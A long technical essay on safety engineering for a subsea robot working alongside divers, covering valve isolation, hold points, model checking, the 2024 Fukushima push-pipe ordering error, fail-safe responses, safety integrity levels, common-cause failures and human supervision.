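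Lockout means physically preventing a valve or switch from moving. The Norwegian guide requires a physical barrier on every actuator-controlled valve, secure enough that the valve cannot move if power or air is lost. Valves A and B probably have their own actuators, so they would need barriers too. Code that forbids the planner to open them is useful, but it does not physically prevent them from moving.

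HSE takes a similar view in answers published as HSM's *HSE webinar follow-up* (2026). It says most organisations it sees now manage isolations with electronic systems, which can list every isolation and locked valve. Even so, someone from the site should show a visiting technician that the isolated section has no leakage or pressure inside before anyone opens it. Every valve in an isolation needs a test. A valve the crew cannot test may still hold back some of the flow, but it does not count as proven.

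HSE typically sees one to four incidents a year that involve a failed isolation. It says many of the failures it investigates or finds on inspection come from mistakes by people whose employers had judged them competent. That is a fair argument for letting software keep the checklist, since software won't skip a step because the shift is nearly over.

It is harder for software to decide how much isolation is enough. Norwegian Oil and Gas compared five operators and found that they disagreed. For short jobs at higher pressures with people always present, one accepted a single barrier for up to three hours, while another wanted two. A solid blank gives more protection, but fitting one can also increase exposure because someone has to open the pipe. For work lasting under a day, HSE therefore accepts that two tested valves with a vent between them may sometimes be safer than a blank. The example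 job closes only one valve on each side. A checker could enforce a rule that requires two, but a named engineer has to choose the rule and answer for any exception.

IMCA's *Guidelines for isolation and intervention* apply even when divers work on equipment designed for ROVs. Under the guidelines, planners should identify neighbouring live systems that could affect the isolation. The guidelines date from 2009, and IMCA made no technical changes when it updated them in March 2025.

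A hold point is a place in the procedure where work stops until someone has made a named check. The best place for one is just before a mistake becomes dangerous or hard to undo, which in the example means before steps 5, 7 and 9. A reasonable division of the checks would be:

| Condition | What should confirm it |
|---|---|
| The steps are in a permitted order, the permit is in date and every signature is present | Software |
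| The latest pressure reading is recent enough | Software |
| A and B are closed | Position sensors and a pressure test of each valve |
| The pressure difference at the seal is zero | A gauge on the isolated section and a reading of the sea pressure beside it |
| The robot is at rest and far enough away | A sensor separate from the planner |
| The locks are on the right valves | A named person who did not prepare the plan, using live video |
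| The isolation is good enough for this job | A named engineer |
| The divers may enter, and later both are clear | The diving supervisor |

Software may confirm facts about records, such as whether somebody signed a form, from the records alone. The planner needs a measurement to confirm the state of a pipe. Its own command to close a valve is not evidence that the valve closed.

### Behaviour trees and model checking

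Changes during the work can disrupt even a well-ordered plan. Many robot developers handle these with a behaviour tree, a technique borrowed from computer games. The program runs through the tree from the top many times a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence works through its branches in order and stops at the first one that fails. A fallback tries its branches in order until one works.

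For step 7, the tree could try the following sequence first:

1. Are A and B locked?
2. Is the latest pressure difference zero, and is the reading recent?
3. Is the robot at rest and at least 4 metres away?
4. Does the diving supervisor's order still stand?
5. Show the divers "continue".

If any check fails, the tree falls back to a second branch that stops the robot and warns the diving supervisor to bring the divers out. For example, if the robot starts to drift, check 3 fails on the next pass, a fraction of a second later.

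Engineers can prove from the structure of the tree that "continue" appears only if all four checks have just succeeded. This no longer holds if the sequence records which branches have succeeded and skips them on later passes. Such sequences are useful when a branch is a long action that the robot should not repeat, but here the tree would check the isolation only once, as the divers went in. The proof also does not cover how long people take to react. The tree can cut power to a thruster at once, but a diver with both hands inside a valve needs time to get clear.

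A model-checking program examines every state that a simplified model of a system can reach, while ordinary testing tries only some sequences of events. If a rule fails in any state, the program prints the sequence of events that led there. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson developed the method in the early 1980s, as did Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, working separately.

A model of the seabed job can be very small. Take seven yes-or-no facts: whether A is open, whether B is open, whether both are locked, whether the line is really at sea pressure, whether the record shows that it is, whether the robot is clear and at rest, and whether divers are in the work area. That gives 2⁷, or 128, possible states. The safety rule is

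G (D → E)

where D means that divers are in the work area, E means that the line is really at sea pressure, and G means "at every moment". In words, whenever divers are in the work area, the line must be at sea pressure.

If only the planner, the robot and the divers can act, the order of the ten-step list passes. But the platform crew can also operate valves. IMCA's *Diving operations in support of intervention on wellheads and subsea facilities* (2023) calls hazard identification and control of the work critical, especially when production continues during the dive. Once the model allows the platform crew to move any unlocked valve, the rule fails:

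1. The planner closes A and B.
2. The line reaches sea pressure, and the planner records a zero difference.
3. The platform crew opens B for a test, which changes the pressure, and closes it again.
4. The planner finds both valves closed and locks them.
5. The robot removes the actuator and moves clear.
6. The divers enter.

According to the record, every precondition in the table is met. The mistake is in the ten-step list, which puts proving the pressure before locking the valves. The fix is to take a new reading after the locks go on, at the hold point before step 5, and another before step 7. If either reading is wrong, the crew has to equalise the line again. With that change, the rule holds in every state the model can reach. Norwegian Oil and Gas avoids the problem by putting the demonstration of zero energy last, just before the work starts.

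The model still leaves out a lot. Its valves never leak, for example, whereas HSE expects operators to keep checking an isolated section for pressure build-up. Adding detail quickly makes the model harder to check, because each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, and 30 more would bring the total to about 137 billion. Distances and speeds are harder still to include, which is one reason why checking collision avoidance also requires other methods.

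A model of any size supports only a conditional proof: the divers never enter at the wrong pressure if the record matches what is on the seabed and the model includes everything that can change the pressure. If the tags on two neighbouring valves have been swapped, the robot closes and locks the wrong valve and reads a gauge on the wrong section of pipe. The divers are then in danger even though the proof is mathematically valid.

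### Five pipes in the wrong order

In July 2024, several people in turn failed to notice a wrong record of this kind at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was preparing to take the first sample of melted fuel from Unit 2. Five numbered pipes would push a telescopic device into the containment vessel through an existing opening. Workers had to thread a cable through the pipes and then join them to the device one after another. Each pipe was 1.5 metres long, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal attempt halted at Fukushima Daiichi*.

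TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) traces how five pipes that should have been in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ended up in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5.

On 27 July contractors brought all five pipes into the reactor building and began moving them to a passageway nearer the device. Dose rates marked on TEPCO's map of the area run from 0.5 to 4 millisieverts an hour. At the top of that range, a worker would reach Britain's annual limit in five hours. The crew had moved pipes 2 to 5 when their doses approached the amount planned for the day, so they stopped and left pipe 1 behind. They were anxious to get out and made no final check. They mistakenly believed they had moved all five pipes and reported this to the main contractor's work manager, who accepted the report and, because of the radiation, did not go to look.

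On 28 July the manager told the workers to start threading the cable. They had four pipes in front of them, but assumed pipe 1 was already in the device and threaded the cable through pipes 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Later that day the manager counted four pipes and realised that one was missing. He found it where the crew had left it and took it to the passageway, assuming it was pipe 2 without reading its number. Pipes 2, 3 and 4 share a design, so he reasoned that it could go in just ahead of pipe 5 without affecting how the device worked. This would also spare the workers the extra dose from rearranging the whole row. They did as he asked and finished on 29 July.

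The pipe was in fact number 1, which looks the same from outside but lacks the screw holes the others have for mounting a rack. TEPCO staff confirmed that the cable was in but did not check the order, because they expected the work to go as it had in training.

Workers did not find the error until 22 August. That morning, they pushed the device up to the isolation valve, which separates the containment vessel from the outside. As they prepared to attach the first push pipe, they found in a final on-site check that it was the wrong one, and stopped. TEPCO reported no effect on safety or the environment.

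TEPCO named the lack of checks as the main cause. It had concentrated on tasks that obviously affected safety and treated carrying and unpacking pipes as general preparation, which its staff did not inspect. Workers had also never rehearsed moving the pipes. When they practised threading the cable, the pipes were already in the right order, so nobody had to read the numbers. In the reactor building, workers in full-face masks could not always see the numbers, and operators in the remote control room could not see them at all.

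The company promised to review its checks for the whole operation, including preparation, and to stop work whenever it could not confirm that a task had gone to plan. It had people experienced in difficult field work review the procedures, and it looked for differences between the mock-up and the reactor building. The written procedure would state each pipe's position. TEPCO's *Completion of the correction of the order of push pipes* (2024) reports that workers rearranged the pipes on 7 and 8 September. They put the numbers where people could read them both through a mask and through a remote camera, and added tape in different colours.

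The cameras and markings are probably the most valuable of these remedies. An inspector who spends three minutes in a dose rate of 4 millisieverts an hour receives 0.2 millisieverts each time, so the need to limit doses will always weigh against a rule that requires more inspections in person. Reading a number by camera adds nothing to the operator's dose.

### The retrieval since 2024

Work restarted in September 2024 but soon stopped again when cameras on the device failed, possibly because of the radiation. TEPCO replaced the cameras and resumed work on 28 October, according to ANS's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024). TEPCO collected samples on 7 November 2024 and 23 April 2025, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The samples weighed about 0.9 grams in total, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*.

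The next tool is a robotic arm about 22 metres long. Operators move it from a control room with programs that TEPCO has tested on full-size mock-ups, because the arm has only 10 to 20 millimetres of clearance in the opening. Its joints have brakes that lock when the power goes off. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) reports that one brake would not release in July 2026, although the joint had passed its tests at another site before delivery. TEPCO found the fault while the isolation valve was still closed and the arm was outside the containment vessel, where it is much easier to repair. This stage is a good place for a hold point, and the failure shows why a planner should not treat a pass at the test site as permanent.

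The arm went in on 2 October 2026 after four postponements, as Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reports. On the first day, operators opened the valve, moved the arm in by about 1.2 metres, washed away deposits and closed the valve again, according to Jiji Press' *福島第１原発２号機を調査＝ロボットアーム、格納容器内に*. They plan to clear obstructions and map the interior before taking a few more grams of debris in 2027.

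Software may later take over more of the control. Kim (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that Japan's government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium on using AI-controlled robots for jobs such as debris removal.

### What a planner would have needed

To catch the error in July 2024, a planner would have needed a separate entry for each pipe's location, because a single entry for "pipes moved" can't describe a job that stops after four of the five. The record for 27 July would then have shown pipe 1 in its old location, and the checker would have blocked the start of the cable work. The entries would also have had to come from a person or system that had read the pipe numbers. If the planner had used the crew's report, it would have marked all five pipes as moved and issued the same instruction as the manager did.

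Other plausible checks would not have caught the problem either. Counting the pipes would have exposed the gap on the morning of 28 July, but not after the manager brought the fifth pipe. A check that the cable was in place would have passed, as it did for TEPCO.

A planner that could revise its own plan might have reproduced the manager's solution. He presumably believed that pipes 1, 3, 4 and 5 were in place, so that adding "pipe 2" ahead of pipe 5 would give 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. That order would have worked, because pipes 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable. His reasoning was sound and saved dose, as a designer would want from a planner, but he had the wrong pipe.

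A camera might not have helped either. If developers had trained an image-recognition network on the mock-up, where the first pipe in the row was always pipe 1, the network could have learned to identify pipes by position instead of number, and it would still have done well in every rehearsal.

The final check worked because someone compared the actual pipe with the plan while stopping was still easy. The pipes' design gave some further protection, since World Nuclear News reports that they could not have been connected correctly in the wrong order. A seabed job may lack this protection, because two neighbouring valves of the same model will accept the same actuator.

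The planner's record should therefore show whether each fact came from a measurement, a person who looked, a report, or an inference from an earlier step. Only measurements and direct observations by a person should count at a hold point before divers enter. Even a legible tag is weak evidence of a valve's identity, because someone may have put it on the wrong valve. A better test, before step 2, is to have the platform crew make a small, agreed pressure change in the line they intend to isolate and see whether the gauge beside the robot responds. If it does not, the robot may be at the wrong valve, and the job should stop.

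## What the robot should do when something fails

Most factory machines are safe when switched off, so if someone reaches into a press, cutting its power is nearly always right. But an underwater robot that loses power beside a diver may become more dangerous, because the water keeps moving it. Engineers therefore have to choose a response for each failure at each step of the job, and show that it will happen when needed.

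### The safe state depends on the moment

If a diver's umbilical catches on the robot in step 7, the crew should hold the robot still while the diver gets free, and isolate its thrusters if conditions allow. IMCA advises against switching an ROV off in this situation because the current could sweep it into the diver. Isolating the thrusters stops the blades but can leave the cameras and sensors running. It is a good choice when the robot is resting on the seabed, but not when it is hovering up-current of the diver.

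Electrical faults can call for the opposite response, cutting the power. An ROV's tether carries power, so IMCA wants crews to isolate it electrically before a diver tries to untangle it. IMCA also wants them to monitor the insulation throughout the dive and stop the diver and ROV working together if the readings leave the acceptable range. If the insulation starts to fail while a diver is caught on a hovering ROV, it is dangerous either to leave the power on or to cut it. A fixed rule in the software is unlikely to get every case right, so the diving supervisor should decide.

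The stop button in the example job needs an exact definition for the same reason. It could make the robot hold position against the current, shut down its thrusters and arm, or cut all power. If the robot is hovering near divers, the button should make it hold position.

The table below gives plausible responses for three steps, assuming a current of half a metre per second, a gripper that locks shut when the power fails, and a voice line to the divers that does not depend on the robot.

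| Failure | Step 5: robot removes the old actuator | Step 7: divers fit the seal | Step 9: robot fits the new actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost power | Gripper stays locked; crew recovers the robot and its load before anyone enters | Divers leave, keeping out of the robot's drift path | Gripper stays locked; divers stay out; valves A and B stay locked |
| Lost link | Set the load down at the agreed spot and wait | Stay still; divers leave | If the actuator is seated, hold it there; if not, back away and set it down |
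| Lost position | Stop travelling; if the actuator is still on the valve, keep hold of it | Hold still with minimum thrust; divers leave at once | Stop the approach and wait for a pilot |

The right response to a failure depends on what the robot is doing, and a lost link is the clearest example. A robot working alone can reasonably return to its garage when it loses contact. In step 7, however, returning could drag a tether that has wrapped around an umbilical. In step 5, freezing could leave the robot holding a 300-kilogram load in mid-water until the link returns.

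The response to a lost position in step 7 follows IMCA's advice to disoriented pilots, who should try to hold position with minimum thrust while calmly reassessing. They must also tell the diving supervisor immediately, and the planner should send the same warning automatically. If a load falls or swings in step 5, it may hit a valve, so the crew should repeat the pressure check before any diver enters.

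The divers would be safer still if a failure needed no response at all. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) call for designs in which a failure makes the plant safer or has no significant effect. If neither is possible, the plant's condition should at least worsen slowly. A hovering robot does not meet this standard, because it starts to drift as soon as its thrusters stop. A robot parked on the seabed down-current of the valve, with its thrusters already isolated, comes much closer to meeting it. IMCA already recommends ballasting work-class ROVs to be heavier than water, so that they cannot carry a diver out of the permitted depth range. Step 6 should probably read "move clear and park" instead of "move clear and hold still". To park the robot, the crew would need firm ground with no pipes under it, and time for the silt to settle.

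The robot also needs a rule for what to do when a fault clears. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft now out for consultation, states that safety actions should not reset themselves, even if the original fault has gone. If the robot's link comes back after 30 seconds, the planner should go back to the last hold point rather than carry on from where it left off, because the divers, the load or the valves may have moved.

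### Two ways to keep a robot off a pond wall

Cutting the power works much better in a nuclear storage pond. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) sets out a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent-fuel pond more than 10 metres deep. The robot is very loosely based on a surface vehicle called Lilypad. ONR and the nuclear company Sellafield Ltd commented on the case. The robot navigates with an image classifier, a machine-learned program that labels what the camera sees. The analysis concentrates on one hazard, the robot hitting the pond wall or something stored in the pond.

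Anderson and Dennis estimate that a collision would give a worker a dose of less than 2 millisieverts, a tenth of the British annual limit, and would give the public no dose. In *Argument A1.2* of the safety case, they assume that any water that escapes comes from the top 5 centimetres of the pond and that a bund, or containing wall, catches it. The estimate draws on general experience of such ponds, and a real operator would have to replace it with figures for its own site.

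Method 1 surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a small switch that opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. This is a guard because it is separate from the robot's control system and works whatever the software is doing. It cannot steer the robot around an obstacle or back it away from one, but it is so simple that engineers can predict how it will behave and estimate how often it will fail.

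Method 2 lets the robot steer away from obstacles. It adds a second obstacle sensor, such as an ultrasonic or laser rangefinder, to the image classifier. The two are combined in a one-out-of-two vote, so a warning from either is enough. A rule-based program then chooses the manoeuvre, repeatedly sensing, applying its rules and acting. Because the rules are explicit, a model checker can search them for unsafe behaviour. MCAPL, the software framework that Anderson and Dennis discuss, allows the program's actual code to be checked instead of a simplified model.

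One-out-of-two voting, in which the robot acts if either sensor detects an obstacle, misses fewer obstacles than a single sensor but gives more false alarms. Suppose each sensor misses 1 obstacle in 100 and gives a false alarm in 1 check in 100, and that their errors are independent. Together they miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 but give false alarms in about 2 checks in 100. If the robot acted only when both sensors agreed, it would miss about 2 obstacles in 100 and give false alarms in 1 check in 10,000. A designer cannot just choose the most sensitive arrangement, because a false alarm that wastes a little time in a pond could interrupt a lift halfway on the seabed.

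Anderson and Dennis make no safety claim for the image classifier, because they did not think anyone could yet justify one for machine-learned software. The vote allows them to omit that claim because the second sensor can still detect a wall that the classifier misses. Their safety claim therefore depends on that sensor and the rules.

The classifier still affects the risk. *Argument A1.2* allows for up to two collisions and two splashing incidents a year if nothing intervenes, and for Method 2 it attributes them to the classifier's errors. If the guard fails once in 10,000 demands, four demands a year would lead to an accident about once every 2,500 years. If a worse classifier led to 40 demands a year, there would be an accident about once every 250 years. Anderson and Dennis also warn that frequent demands would wear out the guard and encourage operators to ignore or disable it. An operator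 should therefore count how often the guard acts, even if it works every time.

Method 2 does slightly worse on these figures, failing 3 times in 10,000, which leads to an accident about once in 830 years. If the dose could be between 2 and 20 millisieverts, *Argument A1.2* suggests either fitting the whiskers as well or adding a timer that cuts the propeller power when the software has not avoided the obstacle in time. It also warns that ONR might consider the whiskers practicable even at the lower dose, in which case the operator would have to fit them under ALARP. An avoidance system may therefore be used alongside a simple guard and seldom replace it.

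Anderson and Dennis thought only Method 1 was ready to use. MCAPL is academic software that depends on Java, whereas a safety system would preferably use a real-time operating system and a language made for safety-critical work. They also knew of no program that could check timing in the actual code, so engineers could prove that the robot would turn away from a wall but would need separate timers to make sure it turned soon enough. They thought the methods for doing all this existed but still lacked the necessary tools.

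Since then, standards seem to have advanced more than tools. In July 2024 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7009, a standard for fail-safe design in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for building and using fail-safe mechanisms. Its scope includes procedures for testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, "on a scale from weak to strong", according to StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Such a scale could help buyers compare robots, but a good score would need to be tied to a specific job, because reliably cutting power, which would be a safe response in a pond, would be dangerous beside a diver in a current.

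In its 2026 draft, ONR tells designers to avoid complexity in safety systems. Where a safety system relies on software, ONR asks for independent assessment of both the development process and the resulting design. These expectations suit the whiskers much better than the rule-based program.

The whiskers would not protect the divers in step 7 from a hovering robot, because it would keep drifting. If the crew parks the robot first, a simple guard could protect the divers by detecting any movement and cutting power to the thrusters and arm, leaving the robot where it is.

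### How reliable a protection has to be

Engineers grade protections by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from the international standard IEC 61508. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh define safety integrity as the probability that a safety function will do its job under all stated conditions within a stated time. The levels have these ranges, as listed by the software company itemis:

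| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The per-demand figures are for protections that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly figures are for those that work often or all the time. Software that keeps a hovering robot away from divers for 40 minutes would belong in the hourly column because it has to work throughout.

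The pond guard's target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is at the strictest end of SIL 3. To reach it, the design in *Argument A1.2* uses SIL 4 switches and relays in four channels, each able to cut the power on its own. *Argument A1.2* still describes the target as hard to reach, and suggests adding a short-range analogue sonar that stops the propellers when something lies ahead.

These ranges cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. They are much less useful for mistakes in software or in the specification, because a wrong line of code fails every time the same circumstances arise. itemis notes that nobody can meaningfully give such faults a probability, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for the development process. ONR likewise tells its inspectors that computer-based safety systems are "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment".

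British nuclear operators use two kinds of evidence to justify the safety of software. They show that the developers followed a well-controlled process, and they have the finished software and its test programme checked independently. Anderson and Dennis list statistical testing and automatic code analysis as examples of these checks. A supplier that offers only a SIL certificate for the electronics has provided no evidence about the software, which is the part most likely to go wrong in a new kind of robot.

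### When two protections fail together

An operator who can't get one very reliable protection may use two ordinary ones. Suppose two devices can each stop the robot from reaching a diver, and each fails 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 10% of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both. The calculation becomes:

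- shared failures: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001
- independent failures of both: (0.90 × 0.01)² = 0.000081
- total: 0.001081, or about 1 in 925

The pair now fails about 1 time in 1,000, more than ten times as often as multiplying the two failure probabilities would predict, and drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. A third device of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared 0.001 probability of failure would remain. According to ONR's 2026 draft, common-cause failure limits overall reliability however many duplicates there are.

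The 10% is an assumption, but field data suggest it is not pessimistic. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and separated independent failures from those with a shared cause. From these they proposed shared fractions of 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for gas and fire detectors, and 20% for fire dampers. An industry handbook had previously given 5 to 7%. In the example, both devices would fail about 1 time in 1,700 with a shared fraction of 5%, and about 1 time in 480 with 20%.

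Hauge and colleagues also found that shared failures varied widely between sites, and some sites had none for certain equipment. They compared devices of the same type, so a sonar and a contact switch probably have fewer failures in common, though both may depend on the same power supply or technician.

ONR's 2014 principles limit such claims. For a simple system, the claimed rate of common-cause failure should generally be no better than 1 in 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel one, the limit may have to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. ONR does not regulate seabed repairs, but an operator with a new guard for a new kind of robot would find it hard to argue for a figure much better than 1 in 1,000. To claim a better figure, the operator would need protections that work on different principles and come from different makers or design teams.

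A shared failure nearly killed a diver in the British North Sea on 18 September 2012, according to CADC's *Dynamically Positioned Vessel Run-off / Severance of Bell Diver’s Umbilical* (2012). The diving vessel Bibby Topaz was using dynamic positioning, in which computers run the thrusters to keep a ship in place. Riviera's *HSE issues warning after DSV suffers DP incident* reports that the system was rated class 2. That rating requires at least two independent computer systems, with no shared part, including the data links, that could disable them all.

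IMCA's *Serious DP diving incident* (2013) describes a failure on an unnamed ship while two divers were working 90 metres down inside a drilling template, a frame on the seabed. The ship's redundant data network jammed, and the control computers lost contact with the modules that pass commands to the thrusters. The modules then switched, as designed, to their "failsafe" setting, which for the thrusters was zero thrust.

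The ship drifted 240 metres, or 190 metres according to Marine Technology News. One diver's umbilical snagged on the template and broke, which cut off his main gas supply, hot water and communications. He switched to his emergency gas and climbed onto the template's roof. The crew took manual control of the thrusters and brought the ship back, and the other diver recovered him unconscious. He had been there for about 40 minutes, according to Marine Technology News. He made a full recovery.

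HSE's *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications* (2013) explains how one fault can defeat a duplicated network. A module that needs both data lines is connected to both, so if it develops a fault and keeps trying to transmit, it can block them both. The investigators found a loose fuse connection and several earthing faults, but did not definitively establish the cause of the blockage. HSE told operators whose safety cases relied on a class 2 system to find out how its network was built.

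With divers connected to the ship, zero thrust had the same effect as switching off an entangled ROV, though it may be a reasonable setting when nobody is beneath the ship. The thrusters still worked, and the crew could still steer by hand.

The manufacturer issued a firmware update for the jamming. ADCI's *Informational Update 2013* (2013) reports that another diving vessel with the update installed later drifted off because someone had pressed the button that switches position-keeping from automatic to manual. The ship had worked for 46 months without a positioning incident. The update had addressed only one of the ways a single event could defeat the system.

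The seabed job could have a shared failure of this kind at the surface. If the robot's tether and the divers' umbilicals hang from the same ship and it drifts, it can pull on all of them at once. It could drag even a parked robot across the seabed while the divers are trying to get back to their bell. The operator could reduce this risk by running the robot from a seabed garage or a second vessel, though a second vessel adds a risk of collision.

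### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

A robot can also become unsafe when nothing in it has broken, because the current has risen or the water has turned murky. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), includes a stage for robots that leave their operating domain. At this stage, developers should show that the robot will detect that it has left, make the transition safely and behave sensibly outside.

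Noticing that the robot has reached an operating limit is hard because sensors often cannot measure the limit directly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operating domain has a maximum rainfall. The car has no dedicated rain gauge, so it uses the sensor for the windscreen wipers and treats the signal for fast wiping as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the true limit. A subsea robot might similarly judge visibility by whether its camera can still read a marker at a known distance.

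Readings can also be late, noisy or wrong, and sensors drift as they age. The usual remedy is to leave a safety margin. For example, a drone that can safely fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of up to 20, might treat 12 as its limit.

In the seabed job, the margin has to cover the time the robot needs to stop safely as well as the sensor's errors. Assume that tests have shown the robot can lift the actuator in currents of up to 0.60 metres per second. The current meter may read 0.05 too low. It takes a minute to average out the noise, and the robot needs another nine minutes to set the load down. If the current can rise by 0.01 metres per second each minute, it may gain 0.10 in those ten minutes. The robot should begin to set the load down when the meter reads 0.45:

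0.60 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.45 metres per second

If the current hovers around 0.45, the robot could start putting the load down, pick it up again when the reading falls to 0.44, and repeat this for an hour. Hawkins and colleagues call this flip-flopping. They suggest treating the robot as outside its operating domain for a minimum time, and making it quicker to leave the domain than to return. For example, the planner might require the current to stay below 0.35 for 20 minutes before the lift can resume.

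Developers should examine four situations: approaching the edge from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and coming back in. In each, the robot may recognise the edge too early or too late, see an edge that is not there, miss a real one, or hold its conclusion too briefly or too long. Even recognising the edge too early could cause harm, because in step 9 it could make the robot abandon an actuator it had nearly secured. Hawkins and colleagues add that tests can only sample a complicated edge, so developers may also need simulation and analysis.

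They then describe four states, according to who is in control and whether conditions are inside the operating domain:

| | Inside the operating domain | Outside the operating domain |
|---|---|---|
| Software in control | State 1: normal work | State 2: nobody has shown this to be safe |
| Person in control | State 3: a pilot has taken over | State 4: a pilot works in conditions too hard for the software |

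The most worrying move is from state 1 to state 2, when the current passes the limit and the software carries on. The robot should spend little time in state 2, and may leave it by returning to its operating domain. Moving to state 3 or 4 should be safe if someone can take control in time. The robot should never move from state 3 or 4 to state 2, because the software would then have taken control in conditions it could not handle. A simple interlock could block that move.

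When divers are in the water, the crew should treat a return from state 3 or 4 to state 1 as a hold point, where the diving supervisor has to agree before the software takes over again. Hawkins and colleagues class this return as normal and expect it to be safe, but a pilot may have moved the robot, its load or its tether before the return, and the planner's record may be out of date.

### Choosing a minimum-risk strategy

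A robot in state 2 that has also lost its link cannot hand over control to anyone, so developers need to decide in advance what it will do alone. Hawkins and colleagues call this plan a minimum-risk strategy. It may be a single action or a set of behaviours, such as the safe mode of a spacecraft. In safe mode, a satellite that loses contact turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands.

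The simplest example from Hawkins and colleagues is an autonomous submersible that should rise again if it sinks below its permitted depth. That would be reasonable in open water, but under a diving vessel, a robot that rises automatically could hit the diving bell or a diver's umbilical. Hawkins and colleagues also say that underwater robots in safe mode must not endanger other vessels or people.

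Suppose that in step 5 the robot has just lifted the old actuator off the valve when the current reaches 0.45 metres per second and the link fails. It has four main options:

- **Rise to the surface.** The robot would carry 300 kilograms towards the ship.
- **Return to the garage.** It would have to travel with a heavy load in a strengthening current.
- **Hold position.** This works for now, but if the current keeps rising, the thrusters may not be able to hold the robot.
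- **Set the load down at the agreed spot.** The robot needs its position and about nine minutes.

Setting the load down is the best choice, because the robot then has nothing left to drop. The strategy also needs a fallback in case the robot loses its position on the way. The robot could then lower the load straight down, provided the survey in step 1 found no pipe or cable there. Both responses require working thrusters and control software. If the thrusters fail too, only the locked gripper and the empty work area protect anyone, so the divers have to stay well outside that area during the lift.

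A good strategy for step 7 depends heavily on what the crew did in step 6. If the robot is already parked, the choice is easier. It stays where it is with its thrusters isolated, and the divers leave. If it is hovering when the current passes the limit, every option has a serious drawback, because it may not be able to hold position for long and moving away could pull on an umbilical.

The people who choose a strategy are often not the ones who would suffer if it failed. Hawkins and colleagues point out that car engineers decide which risks are acceptable for passengers and other road users, and they want developers to write down the basis for such decisions and tell the people affected. In the seabed job those people are the divers, who may reasonably prefer a robot that wastes a day by parking too early to one that tries to finish the lift.

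The divers should also see the strategy work before they depend on it. IMCA wants both crews to know the emergency procedures for recovering the ROV, and strongly recommends drills at the start of a project if the teams are new to combined work. Since any team would be new to working with a planner, the crew could run a practice lift with nobody in the water, cut the robot's link and then its thruster power, and let the divers watch on screen where the robot and its load end up.

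## What a human supervisor can catch, and in how much time

In the example job, a robot supervisor sits ashore with a stop button. The company writing the safety case will want to count that person as a protection, alongside the guard and the minimum-risk strategy. That is reasonable only if the supervisor can usually act before the hazard reaches someone.

### Four ways to oversee a robot

Direct piloting requires live video and a fast link. The pilot steers every movement, so they are already paying attention when something goes wrong, but the work is tiring. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* describes the strain of remote control in fields such as nuclear decommissioning and underwater robotics, and mentions heavy loads, awkward postures and fixed cameras that restrict the operator's view.

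With step-by-step approval, as in Nauticus Robotics' valve work, the communication link can be slower because the robot waits for each approval. But the supervisor has to understand each proposal well enough to refuse a bad one, and that is hard to test. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* reports a small pilot experiment in which participants approved all 14 plans that language models drew up for robots that handle objects. Getting from a request to action took about 198 seconds on average, compared with roughly 300 by hand, and participants reported a low workload. However, software had already removed format and consistency errors from the plans, and 14 approvals are little evidence that people would reject a dangerous plan.

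When a supervisor has the power to stop the robot, it keeps working unless that person intervenes. Researchers call this supervisor "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". According to *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, people on the loop can step in at critical moments but are passive the rest of the time, often with limited information. The communication link has to carry a warning to the supervisor and a stop order back before anyone gets hurt.

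The last option is to review recordings afterwards. This needs no communications link during the work, so it suits an AUV survey. It comes too late to protect divers in the water, but it can show that a guard acted 40 times last month, or that a supervisor approves every step within two seconds.

One job can combine all four. The crew could review the survey before step 2, approve the isolation one step at a time, and supervise the lifts with a pilot ready to take over. After the job, they could go through the recordings of every step.

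### What the link allows

These are rough figures for the main kinds of link. The delay is for a signal to the shore and a reply.

| Link | Delay | Data rate | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre, 300 km | 0.003 s | Gigabits per second | Several live videos |
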